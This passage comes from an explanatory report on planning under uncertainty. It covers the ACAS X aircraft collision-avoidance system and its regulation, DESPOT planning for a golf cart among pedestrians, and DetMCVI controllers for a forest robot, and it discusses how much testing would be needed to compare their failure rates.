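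A proof about the table alone would miss this weakness. Engineers add rules about when the machine may use a stored policy, and a verified failure probability holds for the whole system only if the model includes those rules. The draft design for the helicopter version similarly stops issuing alerts below 200 feet. Lincoln Laboratory expects a much larger benefit if that limit is lowered to 100 feet.

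ACAS X is not yet standard equipment. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (July 2025) described it as still being tested. By January 2026, the FAA had approved the standards for ACAS Xa, but no hardware was available for the type of jet in the accident, and the ACAS Xr standards were still in draft.

In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry collision avoidance, and to require retrofits on existing ones. It also asked the FAA to study lower altitude limits and to require ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace once the standard is ready. A House bill would instead refer the matter to a rulemaking committee. The NTSB believes this does not fully carry out its recommendations.

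Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* that the House and Senate still had competing bills in late July. In September, the NTSB rated the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations as unacceptable, according to Shepardson (2026) in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*.

### Online planners among pedestrians

The best-known road trial of an online POMDP planner used DESPOT on a golf cart. Ye and colleagues report that the cart drove among many pedestrians in real time. *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2015) describes the system and gives its planning rate as about three decisions a second.

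The hidden part of the state is each pedestrian's intended destination. The cart tracks how people walk and updates a belief over their possible destinations. A pedestrian heading for the far side of the road will cross in front of the cart, while one heading along the pavement won't, but their first few steps may look the same. DESPOT plans for both possibilities and can slow the cart until the person's intention is clearer.

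DESPOT chooses only whether the vehicle speeds up, slows down or keeps the same speed, while a separate program plans the path and steers. Having only three actions keeps the search tree small enough to search several times a second.

A cart that moves at walking pace, about 1.5 metres per second, and decides three times a second travels half a metre between decisions, while a car deciding at the same rate at 50 kilometres per hour travels 4.6 metres. The golf-cart trial therefore doesn't establish that the same planner would be fast enough on an ordinary road. Faster hardware and parallel search can shorten planning time. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2018) introduced HyP-DESPOT, which spreads the search over several processor cores and a graphics processor. It was up to several hundred times faster than the original DESPOT in simulated robot tasks, and it also ran in real time on a robot vehicle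 among pedestrians.

Running in real time is difficult for a planner that tracks many people at once, but it doesn't show that the planner is safe. By the 3/n rule, a cart using such a planner would have to drive non-stop at five kilometres per hour for 68 years without a collision to show that it has fewer than one collision per million kilometres. Many trials of automated vehicles also have a person on board who can brake. Each intervention may have prevented a collision, so a collision count means little without the number of interventions.

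Ye and colleagues also used DESPOT as a core part of the strategy that won the 2015 Humanitarian Robotics and Automation Technology Challenge, a robot mine-detection contest. The win shows that the strategy beat the other entries, but it doesn't establish how often the robot misses a mine, which anyone crossing the field would need to know.

### A precomputed controller for a forest robot

Field robots also use stored controllers, especially when they have little computing power. *A Finite-State Controller Based Offline Solver for Deterministic POMDPs* (Schutz, You and colleagues, 2025) introduced DetMCVI for problems in which every action has one fixed result and produces one fixed observation in each state, so the only uncertainty is about which state the machine starts in.

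A typical case is a route that may be blocked. Suppose a robot can take a short track of length 2, which a fallen tree blocks with probability 0.3, or a clear track of length 5. It can see the tree only from halfway along the short track. A robot that tries the short track travels 2 if the track is open, and 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 if it has to turn back. The average is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 7 = 3.5, which is less than 5, so the robot should try the short track first.

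With many uncertain tracks, the number of possible maps grows exponentially. DetMCVI builds a finite-state controller for them one node at a time:

1. It picks a belief that the robot could reach and tries each action in every state that the belief allows.
2. It groups the resulting states by the observation they produce.
3. For each group, it finds the existing node from which the robot would reach the goal most cheaply.
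4. It adds a new node with the cheapest action and links each observation to the node it found.

Because the controller's moves have fixed results, one simulation from a given state gives the exact cost of following the controller from a given node, which the program can store and reuse. POMCP and similar planners need many simulations to estimate the same quantity. The controller stays small because different histories can lead to the same node. For example, a robot may need the same plan after meeting a fallen tree on one track as after meeting a flood on another.

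Schutz and colleagues compared DetMCVI with SARSOP, QMDP trees and AO*, which searches a tree of actions and observations. A QMDP tree uses the same approximation as the ACAS X lookup. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, followed by the number of nodes in the policy. A dash means that SARSOP ran out of memory.

| Task | States | DetMCVI | AO* | QMDP trees | SARSOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
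| Blocked routes, largest | 1.2 × 10²³ | 99.7%; 39 | 72.8%; 11,843 | 79.6%; 13,928 | – |
| Wumpus, largest | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 97.1%; 636 | 4.8%; 97 | 15.5%; 3,773 | – |
| Maze, smallest | 793 | 100%; 493 | 7.9%; 3,645 | 36.6%; 37,992 | 100%; 402 |
| Maze, largest | 3,193 | 99.5%; 1,647 | 2.1%; 13,434 | 17.4%; 260,731 | – |
| Sorting, largest | 5,040 | 91.7%; 1,921 | 0.3%; 401 | 97.9%; 15,819 | – |

DetMCVI's advantage is clearest on the route problem, where its 39-node controller did better than trees with more than 10,000 nodes. It was less successful on small problems. On the smallest maze, SARSOP found much shorter routes and took 8 seconds, compared with DetMCVI's 419. On the sorting task, QMDP trees reached the goal more often after 4 seconds of planning than DetMCVI did after its full five hours.

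QMDP trees did badly on Wumpus, a grid with hidden dangers, and never reached the goal in its smallest version. Schutz and colleagues attribute the poor results to a preference for safe but ineffective actions. This fits a known weakness of QMDP, which doesn't account for the value of gathering information. The approximation suits an aircraft that gets a new measurement every second, but it can leave a robot stuck when the robot must act to get information.

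DetMCVI's controllers, like those of POMCGS, can have gaps. The largest problems had too many possible starting states to include them all, so DetMCVI planned for a sample of them. If the robot then makes an observation that none of the sampled states would produce, the controller may have no entry for it. Schutz and colleagues counted such runs as failures.

DetMCVI also can't build controllers with loops, so it suits tasks that end at a goal and couldn't produce the endless safe movement between the blue and grey cells on the coloured grid.

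An operator guided a four-legged ANYmal D robot through a forest to map it, and the researchers added possible shortcuts to the map. The robot can find out whether a shortcut is passable only by trying it. The researchers created 50 versions of the problem with different starting points, goals and probabilities of blockage, and gave each program 300 seconds to plan.

| Program | Average success rate | Average number of nodes |
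|---|---|---|
| DetMCVI | 95% | 24 |
| QMDP trees | 78% | 1,610 |
| AO* | 7% | 225 |

When DetMCVI and QMDP trees both succeeded, their routes were each about 1 per cent longer than the best route for someone who already knew which paths were open. Most of DetMCVI's failures occurred on two maps where every program did poorly. An engineer would find such a map by testing the controller in simulation before sending the robot out, and could then allow more planning time.

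The 95 per cent figure comes from 50 planning problems built from field data, not from 50 journeys by the robot. These problems test the planner on a realistic map, but in the model a path that was open on the way out is always open on the way back, and the robot never slips.

### What a common test would need

These cases can't be used to rank the two approaches, because their tasks are too different. ACAS X advises a pilot for less than a minute at a time and gets a new measurement every second. The golf cart controls its own speed among dozens of people. The forest robot has no time limit but learns about a path only by walking it. If one system had fewer failures than another, the difference could be due to the task or the method.

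Small trials on real machines, such as the Fetch robot's, don't help much either, because comparing two methods takes many runs when failures are rare, even if both are tested on the same task. It takes about 2,300 runs of each method to distinguish a failure rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent with reasonable reliability. For rates of one and two in a million, it takes more than 20 million runs of each.

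Collision avoidance is the only task in this section on which both precomputed controllers and online planners have been tested, but the tests have little in common. Moss and colleagues ran their online planner only 100 times, on a simplified version of the task. ACAS X, which is precomputed, was tested on very large sets of encounters based on real air traffic and compared only with TCAS.

Those encounter sets would make a good common test. The comparison between ACAS X and TCAS is informative because both systems were tested against the same aircraft on the same paths. Researchers could test an online planner on the same encounters, with the same simulated pilots and sensor errors, and one second for each decision.
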